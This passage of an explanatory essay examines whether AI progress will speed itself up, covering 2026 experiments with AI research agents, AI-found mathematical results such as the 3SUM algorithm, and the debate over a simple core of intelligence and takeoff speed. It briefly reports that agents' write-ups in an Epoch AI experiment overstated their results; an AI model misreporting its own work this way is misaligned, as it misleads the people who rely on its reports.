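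The clearest evidence that progress is speeding itself up would be efficiency gains that kept coming faster while budgets for compute, staff and data stayed flat. Companies are unlikely to freeze their budgets to test this, so researchers need other ways to separate the causes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, possibly replacing some of the human labour with AI. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

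To test whether a particular insight was responsible, researchers would need to compare similar teams with and without it, and follow them long enough to tell a temporary jump in growth from a lasting rise.

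## Can AI systems now supply the insights themselves?

If AI only speeds up engineering, how fast people come up with ideas still limits progress. In the earlier two-process example, the process that AI couldn't improve limited progress in the same way. The feedback cycle can keep accelerating only if AI also gets better at finding ideas.

AI already does much of the engineering in AI research. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes AI systems that increasingly write the tests and check the code, which speeds up everyone who works on AI. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than generating ideas. Two experiments in 2026 directly tested whether AI can generate ideas.

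### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently published in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen this method, and their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results.

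GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the human method.

The comparison is a harder test for the agents than it looks, because it compares them with a published success. Many people who search for a better training method find nothing worth publishing, so most experts would probably also struggle to match a particular successful paper on demand. Epoch AI has also used only one human method for the comparison so far.

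### Answering an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data.

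Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments and full web access. On a six-point scale, the authors gave one paper a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

The agents completed all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. People had to fix only one technical fault, which was in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

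The agents also had reasonable ideas. Both authors thought the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

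These failures seem to come more from poor judgement about which ideas deserved further work than from a shortage of ideas, which fits Weitzman's view of what limits growth.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. They had spent months on their research, while the agents had six days, though the agents didn't use all their time and money. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

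Public records of AI research show a similar division of labour. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people found the Muon optimiser, which cut training time by 21%. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts deep contributions like this with recent ones credited to AI systems. It also describes an AI-written program that ran one step of AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task called the program's strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

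AI agents can also choose their own research questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes five runs that all produced a finished paper, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of an academic workshop. But during 13 earlier trial runs, changes to one or two sentences of the instructions coincided with large shifts in the topics, so a person's choice of research area still seems to have mattered a great deal.

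### Hundreds of solved problems

AI has been far more successful in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. According to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026), the company had given its agents about 4,000 problems, and an average solution took as much computing as three hours of reasoning with a public model. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026), most solutions came from a single prompt, and the solutions covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking.

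*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Finding a counterexample can take more searching than understanding, but counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

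Some of the new results are algorithms. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for connecting all the points of a network using links with the smallest total length. It needs no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

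Solving a famous problem doesn't always produce an insight. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes Jordana Cepelewicz, an editor at *Quanta Magazine*, who similarly complained that people often find new tools while struggling with a problem, whereas AI models "just skip to the end".

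To count as an insight in the sense used here, a solution has to make other problems easier.

### How the 3SUM algorithm works

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and its standard method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Researchers had made only slight improvements to either method in decades, and many suspected that nothing much faster existed. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

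Claude found the main algorithm while working on something else. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard to solve. The model instead found a faster way to solve it, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input.

Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both 3SUM and shortest paths into the problem of finding which pairs of sets in a given list have a member in common. One can write each set as a row of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every member it contains. Multiplying two rows entry by entry and adding up the results gives the number of members the sets share. Matrix multiplication does this for every possible pair, but the list contains only some of the pairs.

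Suppose each side has *N* sets, whose members come from *D* possibilities, and the list has *N*²/√*D* pairs. Checking the listed pairs one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps, and computing all the pairs with fast matrix multiplication takes about *N*². The new algorithm takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 if *N* is at least *D*^18.

It saves work by using the same multiplications for many pairs. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, explain this with a short identity. To calculate *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂, set *p*₃ = 0 and *q*₃ = −*q*₁ − *q*₂, and choose any numbers *x*₁, *x*₂, *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃. For each *j* from 1 to 3, work out

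(*x*₁ + *p*ⱼ)(*y*ⱼ + *q*ⱼ) + (*x*₂ − *p*ⱼ)*y*ⱼ.

Add up the three results and subtract (*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃). What remains is always *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂.

For example, if the *p*s are 2 and 3 and the *q*s are 4 and 5, the answer should be 8 + 15 = 23. When every *x* and *y* is 1, the six products are 15, −1, 24, −2, −8 and 1, which add up to 29. Subtracting the product 2 × 3 = 6 leaves 23.

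This uses seven multiplications where two would do. But the *x*s and *y*s cancel whatever their values, so one can build them from numbers that other answers need. Only the subtracted product is then specific to one answer. Each of the other six helps with *k* answers, so there are 6/*k* shared products per answer. If *k* is 600, 1,000 answers need only 10 shared products between them.

The table shows the multiplications needed when only 100 of the 1,000 answers are wanted.

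| Method | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Calculate each wanted answer separately | 200 |
| Use shared products to calculate all 1,000 answers | 1,010 |
| Use shared products but skip the unwanted private ones | 110 |

For longer rows, the algorithm applies the rule repeatedly, halving the row length each time. It also has to compute the sums that go into each product. Each sum uses numbers from only one of the two matrices, so the algorithm can compute it once and reuse it many times.

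This method is a good example of a new combination of existing ideas. Arnold Schönhage published the underlying identity in 1981, and Don Coppersmith used it for matrix multiplication a year later. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to skip unwanted work using other identities, without success. Claude found that Schönhage's identity has the right structure for skipping that work.

The algorithm has little practical use so far. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, and the algorithm's overheads are enormous.

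### What people have built on the AI results

The new algorithm fits the definition of an insight well, at least in theory. It gives faster methods for comparing branching structures such as folded RNA, finding the second-shortest route through a network, packing the most valuable items into a limited space and many other tasks. People had spent decades showing how to convert these problems into one another, mostly to argue that the problems were hard, since a fast method for one would give a fast method for others. Without that work, the same idea would have helped with far fewer problems.

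Other researchers extended the result within weeks. Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to help simplify the central argument, cutting it from about 18 pages to 7. In *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172* (2026), Majdoddin reduced the exponents to about 1.9945 and 2.9945.

*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, by Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), kept the principle of calculating only the wanted answers but applied it to a different and simpler procedure for combining sets. This produced a faster way to find five, seven or any larger odd number of entries that add up to zero, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left as an open question. In 2010, researchers had already published a way to skip unwanted work in that procedure, so the AI result seems to have led people to a new use for an existing method.

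The idea also has limits. Fischer (2026) explains in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that this kind of algebra suits problems that relate three things at a time, but doesn't easily extend to problems such as finding four equally spaced numbers in a set. Fischer used this apparently harder problem to restore many of the arguments that had relied on 3SUM to show that geometric problems are hard.

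In a case from May 2026, people reused an AI's idea even sooner. OpenAI published a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, researchers adapted the core technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture.

Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that satisfy a long list of short conditions. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes the two discoveries as independent, and the companies dated their papers one day apart. If that is typical, a developer whose AI finds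 a major insight may not have it to itself for long.

These refutations have led to further theory. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) uses such fast counting methods to study what certain kinds of circuits cannot compute. The algorithms are not practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) cites an original bound under which the algorithm beats trying every possibility only when the list has more than 2^8000 conditions.

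An idea contributes to the feedback cycle only if it makes AI research more productive. The most relevant result in OpenAI's October release may be a theoretically faster method for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in training a language model. The method lowered the exponent in the operation count from about 2.37 to 2.25, but Zvi quotes a comment that nobody had yet found a case where it was faster in practice.

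### Will AI research follow mathematics?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI's advances in math to extend to AI development, and thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, but still take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. All three also worked on the Kirgis study, so their essay and the study are not independent.

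The evidence that AI agents succeed less often in AI research than in mathematics is weaker than the headline results suggest. OpenAI's agents solved about 9% of the mathematical problems they tried. An agent with the same success rate in AI research would fail on both of two questions more than 80% of the time, so the two rejected papers don't show that the rate is lower. On the other hand, experts had failed for decades to solve many of the mathematical problems, while people had answered the two AI questions in months.

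A low success rate is also much more useful when successes are easy to recognise. A computer can check a formal proof, so a company can try thousands of problems and automatically discard the failures. In the Kirgis study, experts needed days to grade the work. At a 9% success rate, they would have to read about 11 papers to find a good one.

If AI reviewers reliably recognised good work, companies could use their verdicts to train better research agents, which could make research more like mathematics. In the Kirgis study, the agents' own reviewers rejected every draft and found many of the same faults as the human experts, but one outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Neither paper was good, so the rejections don't show that the agents' reviewers would have recognised a good one.

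Easy checking isn't enough by itself, though. Epoch AI's agents could measure how well their training methods worked, but those methods still fell far short of the human one. A likely reason is that testing each idea takes an experiment, which requires time and computing power, while an agent can work through many steps of a proof by reasoning alone. The Epoch AI result is therefore stronger evidence against Patel's view than the rejected papers are, because it shows a weakness even where progress is measurable.

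Newer models may do better. OpenAI used an unreleased model for its October results, while both tests of AI research relied mainly on older public ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two strongest public ones, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for employees. Better models therefore still fall short on less tidy work, though such work is not the same as inventing a training method.

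Tests of whether AI systems can produce new ideas also go out of date quickly, as Epoch AI found when newer models already knew the answer. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) describes a way around this proposed by Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind. Researchers would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The system might have to work out which questions to ask, unlike an agent that is given a conjecture to prove.

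The result would still be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models are trained on, so the system might fail for lack of training data. If it succeeded, it would have started with many of the necessary ideas, because Einstein had already published special relativity and his idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had developed most of the geometry he needed. Testing AI on a set of less famous discoveries, each with its own cut-off date, would be more informative because it would show how often AI finds a new idea.

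## Could one missing idea make advanced AI suddenly easier to build?

People and AI systems may get better at finding ideas, but they can find a decisive one only if it exists. Some researchers expect someone to discover a general way of learning that brains use and machines lack, and think it would make human-level AI far cheaper to build. Others expect many smaller improvements, or think companies already have the methods they need.

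### A simple core of intelligence

In 2008, Yudkowsky expected insights into intelligence to give some programmers a sudden advantage over others. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his suggestion from that year that general intelligence may have a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". If so, programmers could find most of the necessary insights and see little result until they found the last one.

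*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues in more detail that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that current language models lack. Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it as a single learning method that starts out nearly blank. The instructions for building it fit in the genome. People with this brain design invented farming, science and computers, none of which existed when it evolved. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful learning method is still undiscovered.

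Companies now do a lot of separate work to make AI good at each new job. Byrnes thinks the missing method would make that work unnecessary, whereas many researchers expect AI to take it over. A person can learn industrial design without anyone redesigning their brain, and he expects the same of an AI that learns as people do. If he is right, the method would make nearly every class of problem easier to solve.

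Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics chip would be enough to train such a system from scratch to human level. He also thinks that going from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at almost everything, would take perhaps only 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over two years at most. He compares this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Reaching the level of a skilled human player took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more. The AI wouldn't have to improve its own design for this to happen.

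The estimate of one gaming chip is the least secure part of the argument. It depends on Byrnes's own views about what the brain computes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a large gaming chip. His estimate can therefore be right only if the brain stores what it knows very wastefully. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to use the idea, but if he is right about the method and wrong about the hardware, only organisations with large data centres could use it at first.

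Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also thinks something is missing. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many different ideas, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies put more data and computing power into a method they trusted. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI can do, so he expected a return to research, "just with big computers". He thinks the most basic problem is that models are far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations.

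Three days later, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He has ideas about what it is but won't discuss them, so outsiders can't assess them. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) found other prominent researchers with similar views but little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working.

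### An idea that arrives after the computers

An idea can have a more sudden effect if companies already own the computers needed to use it at full scale. Suppose companies train larger models every year, and each year's increase in computing power adds 10 points to the best model's score. With a new method, the same increase would add 20 points.

| Year | Old method only | New method found in year 1 | New method found in year 5 |
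|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The idea is equally good in both cases, and the score is 100 by year 5 either way. The score rises steadily if researchers find the idea early, but if they find it late, the score rises by 60 points in a single year, a gain that would have taken six years with the old method.

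Researchers discovered the Transformer early, so its advantage over the LSTM grew gradually. If they had discovered it only in 2023 and immediately used it at full scale, the estimated 352-fold gain would have equalled more than four years of growth in training compute.

Companies probably couldn't use a new method immediately, because it would need software, suitable settings and often different chips, and today's chips and software are designed around the Transformer. Reasoning training is a realistic example of how adoption might go. Companies already had large data centres when they found that it worked, and OpenAI increased the computing power behind it tenfold within months. The first gain was still worth less than a year of ordinary progress. Spare computing power lets companies adopt an idea quickly, but the jump will be large only if the idea is very good.

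Large data centres also make new ideas easier to test. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet's developers used two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. He estimated that those 64 chips were equivalent to about two current ones.

### Intelligence as a collection of tools

Hanson doubts that intelligence has a simple core. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, he accepted that if intelligence were simple, the remaining discoveries would be large, because something with ten parts has bigger parts than something with 100,000. But he argued that in schools, companies and whole economies, most of the value comes from many specific tools and relatively little from the most general ones. Records of the best locomotives since about 1800 show a similar pattern, with some visible jumps that make up a small share of the total improvement.

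Hanson suspected that people are misled because they associate intelligence with a mathematician like John von Neumann, who seems to have had a few extraordinary powers, and forget the thousands of ordinary things that everyone can do. He contrasted this picture with insects, which reliably solve many small, messy problems. He thought engineers in 2019 still couldn't solve all of those problems, even with enough computing power.

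His examples are good evidence about typical inventions, but the uniform structure of the cortex is a reason to think that learning could be an exception. However, a system with a uniform structure can still have complex abilities. A Transformer also consists of nearly identical layers and takes only a few hundred lines of code to describe, but most of what it can do comes from billions of parameters learned from people's writing. A simple learning method can therefore still need an enormous amount of specific knowledge. In that case, Yudkowsky would be right that the method is simple, and Hanson would be right that the system has to learn a great deal.

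Hanson also thought in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Progress since then makes that forecast look much too slow, although most of the progress came without the kind of jump he doubted. Many small steps can add up quickly if enough people and computers are producing them.

### Would a weaker version come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different argument for gradual progress in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He expected merely very powerful AI to arrive and change the world before incredibly powerful AI did. In his scenario, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year.

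*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains the reasoning behind this view. If people can do something well in one year, they can usually do it slightly less well in 0.9 years, because most technologies combine many small innovations and still work somewhat without a few of them. For example, early guns were worse than crossbows in several ways, and people improved them over centuries.

The essay also describes two kinds of exception. Sometimes very few people are working on a problem, so a small team can make several advances in a row, as the Wright brothers did. Sometimes nothing works until every part is in place, as with the first nuclear weapons. AI is not a neglected field now, so a sudden jump would probably require an idea that is unusually hard to find or a threshold like the one for a nuclear chain reaction.

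Christiano developed the point in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, arguing that the more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that a big improvement will take a lot of work. Yudkowsky replied that sometimes 20 or 200 people are enough, and that there isn't always an earlier version that gives much of the same benefit.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when a technology could be very profitable. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unresolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize on offer since 2000. That supports his claim that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. But a learning method can be useful long before it is perfect, unlike a proof, which is either complete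 or not.

His better reply is that language models could keep people from noticing weaker versions of a brain-like system. Language models get a wide range of skills from imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to work things out from scratch. Few people would use or fund it until it could do something that language models couldn't. He thinks most of the work lies in reaching that point, and that the same abilities would then take the system well past human level.

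Christiano's argument suggests that developers would use speed, larger networks and many copies to make a weak system useful early, so those advantages wouldn't all arrive at the end. Byrnes replies that something would then have to hold an already impressive system back for years, and he can't think what that would be.

One possible limit is the time an AI needs to gain experience. It might need months to learn whether its business plan worked, however fast its computer is. Weaker versions of such an AI would also be hard to hide in areas where current AI performs poorly. A system that could learn to control an unfamiliar robot in a few hours would be valuable even if it couldn't hold a conversation, and Byrnes accepts that companies might use an early version in robotics. People may therefore get more warning of such a method from robots than from chatbots.

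In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes also draws on the history of language models. He argues that the small gains since the Transformer suggest that researchers quickly get close to the limit of a new method, and he expects this to happen even faster with a method that takes little computing power to test. He doesn't consider the comparison very strong evidence. It is also limited because the first Transformers were far from human level, and companies spent years training larger ones. A new method would avoid that delay only if it needed very little computing power, so this argument also depends on his estimate that one gaming chip would be enough.

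### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, which is a short time in evolution. The two species still share most of their DNA, but human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and only humans have built cities and spacecraft.

Byrnes takes this as evidence for a simple core, because evolution had little time to add many complicated new parts. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement in intelligence were far harder than the last, he would have expected the later step to take much longer. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". This timing also fits his earlier suggestion of a cascade, in which each adaptation made another useful.

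Hanson told AI Impacts that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same structure. He thought humans had become a little better at skills such as watching others, copying their movements and controlling their own hands and voices. Together these abilities let people learn from one another and accumulate discoveries over generations. Without those discoveries, he said, an individual human isn't much more capable than a chimpanzee.

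It is also unclear how strongly evolution selected for intelligence. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that natural selection favoured it only indirectly and intermittently, mostly through social competition, and that human intelligence grew quickly once selection favoured it strongly. AI researchers have always tried to make their systems more capable. If this explanation is right, the sudden change in human evolution came partly from a change in selection that has no clear equivalent in AI.

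In all these accounts, a small biological change could have enormous effects. Hanson's account also includes a threshold, since people could accumulate discoveries only once they could copy one another well enough. The comparison is weaker evidence that the effects would be quick, because modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago and began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Most of the difference between a city and a chimpanzee community arose after the human brain had reached roughly its present form.

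This history's implications for AI depend on why people succeeded. If it was because of a better learning method, AI may still need a comparable one. If it was because of culture, AI already has part of the benefit, since language models learn from a huge record of what people have discovered. But a model usually doesn't learn permanently from the work it does for its users. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel suggested that copies of a model could learn different jobs and then combine what they learned, which people can't do because they can't merge their brains. This could make the model superintelligent in practice, even if nobody improved its learning method further.

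Deaf children in Nicaragua provide evidence for both explanations. They had not grown up with a grammatical language, but they created one after schools brought them together in the late 1970s. Byrnes points out that a language model trained without any grammatical language would not start producing it. The children clearly did more than imitate. But they created the language as a group, and later pupils made it more complex, so their case also shows how much people gain by building on one another's work.

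### Why do models need so much more data than people?

A person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). By adulthood this adds up to around 200 million tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models process. Leading models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times what a person gets, and 200 trillion is a million times as much.

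Patel doubts that the difference comes from knowledge people are born with, because the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have supplied good settings for learning. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically, so Sutskever suspects that people simply have a better way of learning.

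People also take in far more information through their senses than through language. Patel estimates that counting sensory information would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so this extra information doesn't seem to be what makes people smart.

Another possibility is that models are too small, since larger ones learn more from the same text. The equation behind Chinchilla predicts the loss of a model with *N* parameters that learns from *D* tokens:

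loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

Here *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and *A* and *B* are constants. When a company divides its computing power between model size and data to minimize loss, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term, so the two terms add up to about 1.82 times the data term.

An infinitely large model would reduce the size term to zero. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without making the overall loss worse. Because that term depends on *D*^0.28, the model would need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)), which Patel rounds to ten. If the equation holds for models far larger than those used to fit it, making current models larger can't close a gap of 50,000-fold or more.

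Some popular comparisons exaggerate the gap. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but only after years of learning how objects move. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and his colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise things such as ladders and monsters. People then took over 20 minutes to finish the game instead of less than two. Prior knowledge explains much of people's speed at learning one new skill, but it explains Patel's totals less well, because they cover everything a person hears and reads from birth.

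A big gap doesn't show that only one idea is missing. Five independent tenfold improvements would close a 100,000-fold gap. The brain proves that learning from less data is possible, but not that a single principle makes it possible. Sutskever himself said that brain cells may do more computation than people think, which would make the brain's efficiency harder to copy.

### Can companies manage without the missing idea?

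Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the gap probably doesn't matter. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he said his basic view of scaling hadn't changed since 2017 and gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

The economic argument for this view is that a company can train an AI on every public program because it pays for the training once and then uses the result in billions of conversations. It would make no sense to train a person who had to read that much before becoming a competent programmer. Models also learn quickly within a conversation, where they can often follow new instructions or use an unfamiliar program after reading a description of it.

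*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), also from the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes how companies train AI on millions of tasks with answers that a computer can check, betting that it will learn general skills such as noticing mistakes and working on a problem for weeks. Supporters of this approach point out that many supposedly fundamental problems in language research disappeared when models got larger.

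Patel doubted in June 2026 that this would be enough, because the AI needs many attempts at the same task as well as a way to check the results. A thousand copies can each try to fix the same program, but if they all tried to place the same order on a real shopping site, the owner would block them. An AI also can't run in the same election a thousand times, or start the same company again under identical conditions. For tasks like these, it would have to learn from much less experience.

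This is a good reason to think learning efficiency matters for some jobs, but it doesn't show that the gap will last. Patel noted that companies planned to automate AI research first and have AI find a better way to learn. By November, he was much more confident about the pace of progress. In The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026), he predicted that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports that he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "possibly only a couple of months away".

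Byrnes expected language models to remain useful research tools, like search engines, and not to discover the missing method largely by themselves. He also argued that imitation limits them to roughly what people already know. The mathematical results of 2026 count against both claims, since AI supplied the main ideas for solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Reinforcement learning had taken the models well beyond imitation by then, but Byrnes had predicted that this wouldn't be enough either. He set a higher standard for human-like general ability, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. Solving mathematical problems doesn't meet that standard, but it makes it more likely that AI could find whatever is missing.

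### Would anyone recognise the idea?

An important idea can look unimpressive for decades. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned by adjusting the strength of its connections. According to Transformer, most of the field had turned to hand-written rules by 1971. Neural networks became dominant only after AlexNet in 2012, when researchers had much more data and faster chips.

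Sutskever said that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but could test them only in small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. The same might be true of some of today's ideas. The missing method could already be in an old paper that nobody has tried with enough computing power.

How likely this is depends on how well the idea works at small scale. The Transformer's advantage showed in small experiments, while Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data mattered little until training runs were large. An idea like Chinchilla's could cause a sudden jump when somebody tested it on a large computer. But a small team would struggle to discover it, so it doesn't fit the breakthrough Byrnes describes, which needs only a gaming chip.

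Patel asked Sutskever how his company, Safe Superintelligence, would recognise the next Transformer among 50 ideas. The company had raised $3 billion, while public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their computing power among many projects and products, and that his company had enough computing power to show whether its approach worked. If he is right, a small group could still find a major idea before its bigger rivals.

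### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tried to assess whose predictions were better. It credited Yudkowsky with dismissing Cyc, a project to teach a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, which Hanson had considered promising. It sided with Hanson on whether AI systems could easily use one another's knowledge. It also found that progress looked much more like a long series of small insights than a handful of big ones, citing OpenAI head Sam Altman's description of GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.

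One reader objected that the central idea of the Transformer was very simple, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in computing power and engineering. The first system to reach a new level often includes many complications that later developers remove. The reader expected someone to match GPT-4's performance and efficiency within two or three years, using very simple code and no more than two important new insights.

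The comparison's author replied that the question of big or small insights was hard to score because it could mean several things: whether improvements are small, whether many different people make them, whether the final design is complicated, or whether people can tell an important idea from a minor trick when they find it. Hanson could be right that many people contribute while Yudkowsky is right that the final design is simple.

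DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, partly supports the reader's prediction. It performed better than the original GPT-4 with much less estimated training compute, and its basic design is still similar to GPT-2's. But its developers described many separate techniques for making the model efficient and training it reliably, so the code that defines the network omits much of their work.

Later developments have supported both sides. Reasoning training was a fairly cheap idea that improved many abilities, which fits Yudkowsky's view. Competitors soon copied it, and the Dwarkesh Podcast cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months, which fits Hanson's expectation that no group would get far ahead. Better data has also mattered more than better training recipes, at least in Patel and Han's small models. Companies now spend billions of dollars a year on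 training material from human experts, even though AlphaGo Zero had seemed to show that AI could do without human knowledge.

This record of gradual improvement in language models is a poor test of Byrnes's claim, which is about a method that nobody has found. A small system that could learn many unrelated skills from a few hours of experience in each would be much stronger evidence for the claim.

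## How should forecasts of advanced AI allow for breakthroughs?

Nobody has shown a small system that quickly learns many unrelated skills, so forecasters have to estimate when advanced AI will arrive without knowing whether an important idea is missing. The range of dates they should consider depends on whether progress requires one idea, a series of smaller ones, or a feedback cycle that speeds up.

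### One big idea or ten small ones

Suppose human-level AI requires one more idea, and researchers find such ideas at random, on average once every five years. The standard deviation of the wait, which measures how far waits typically fall from the five-year average, is also five years.

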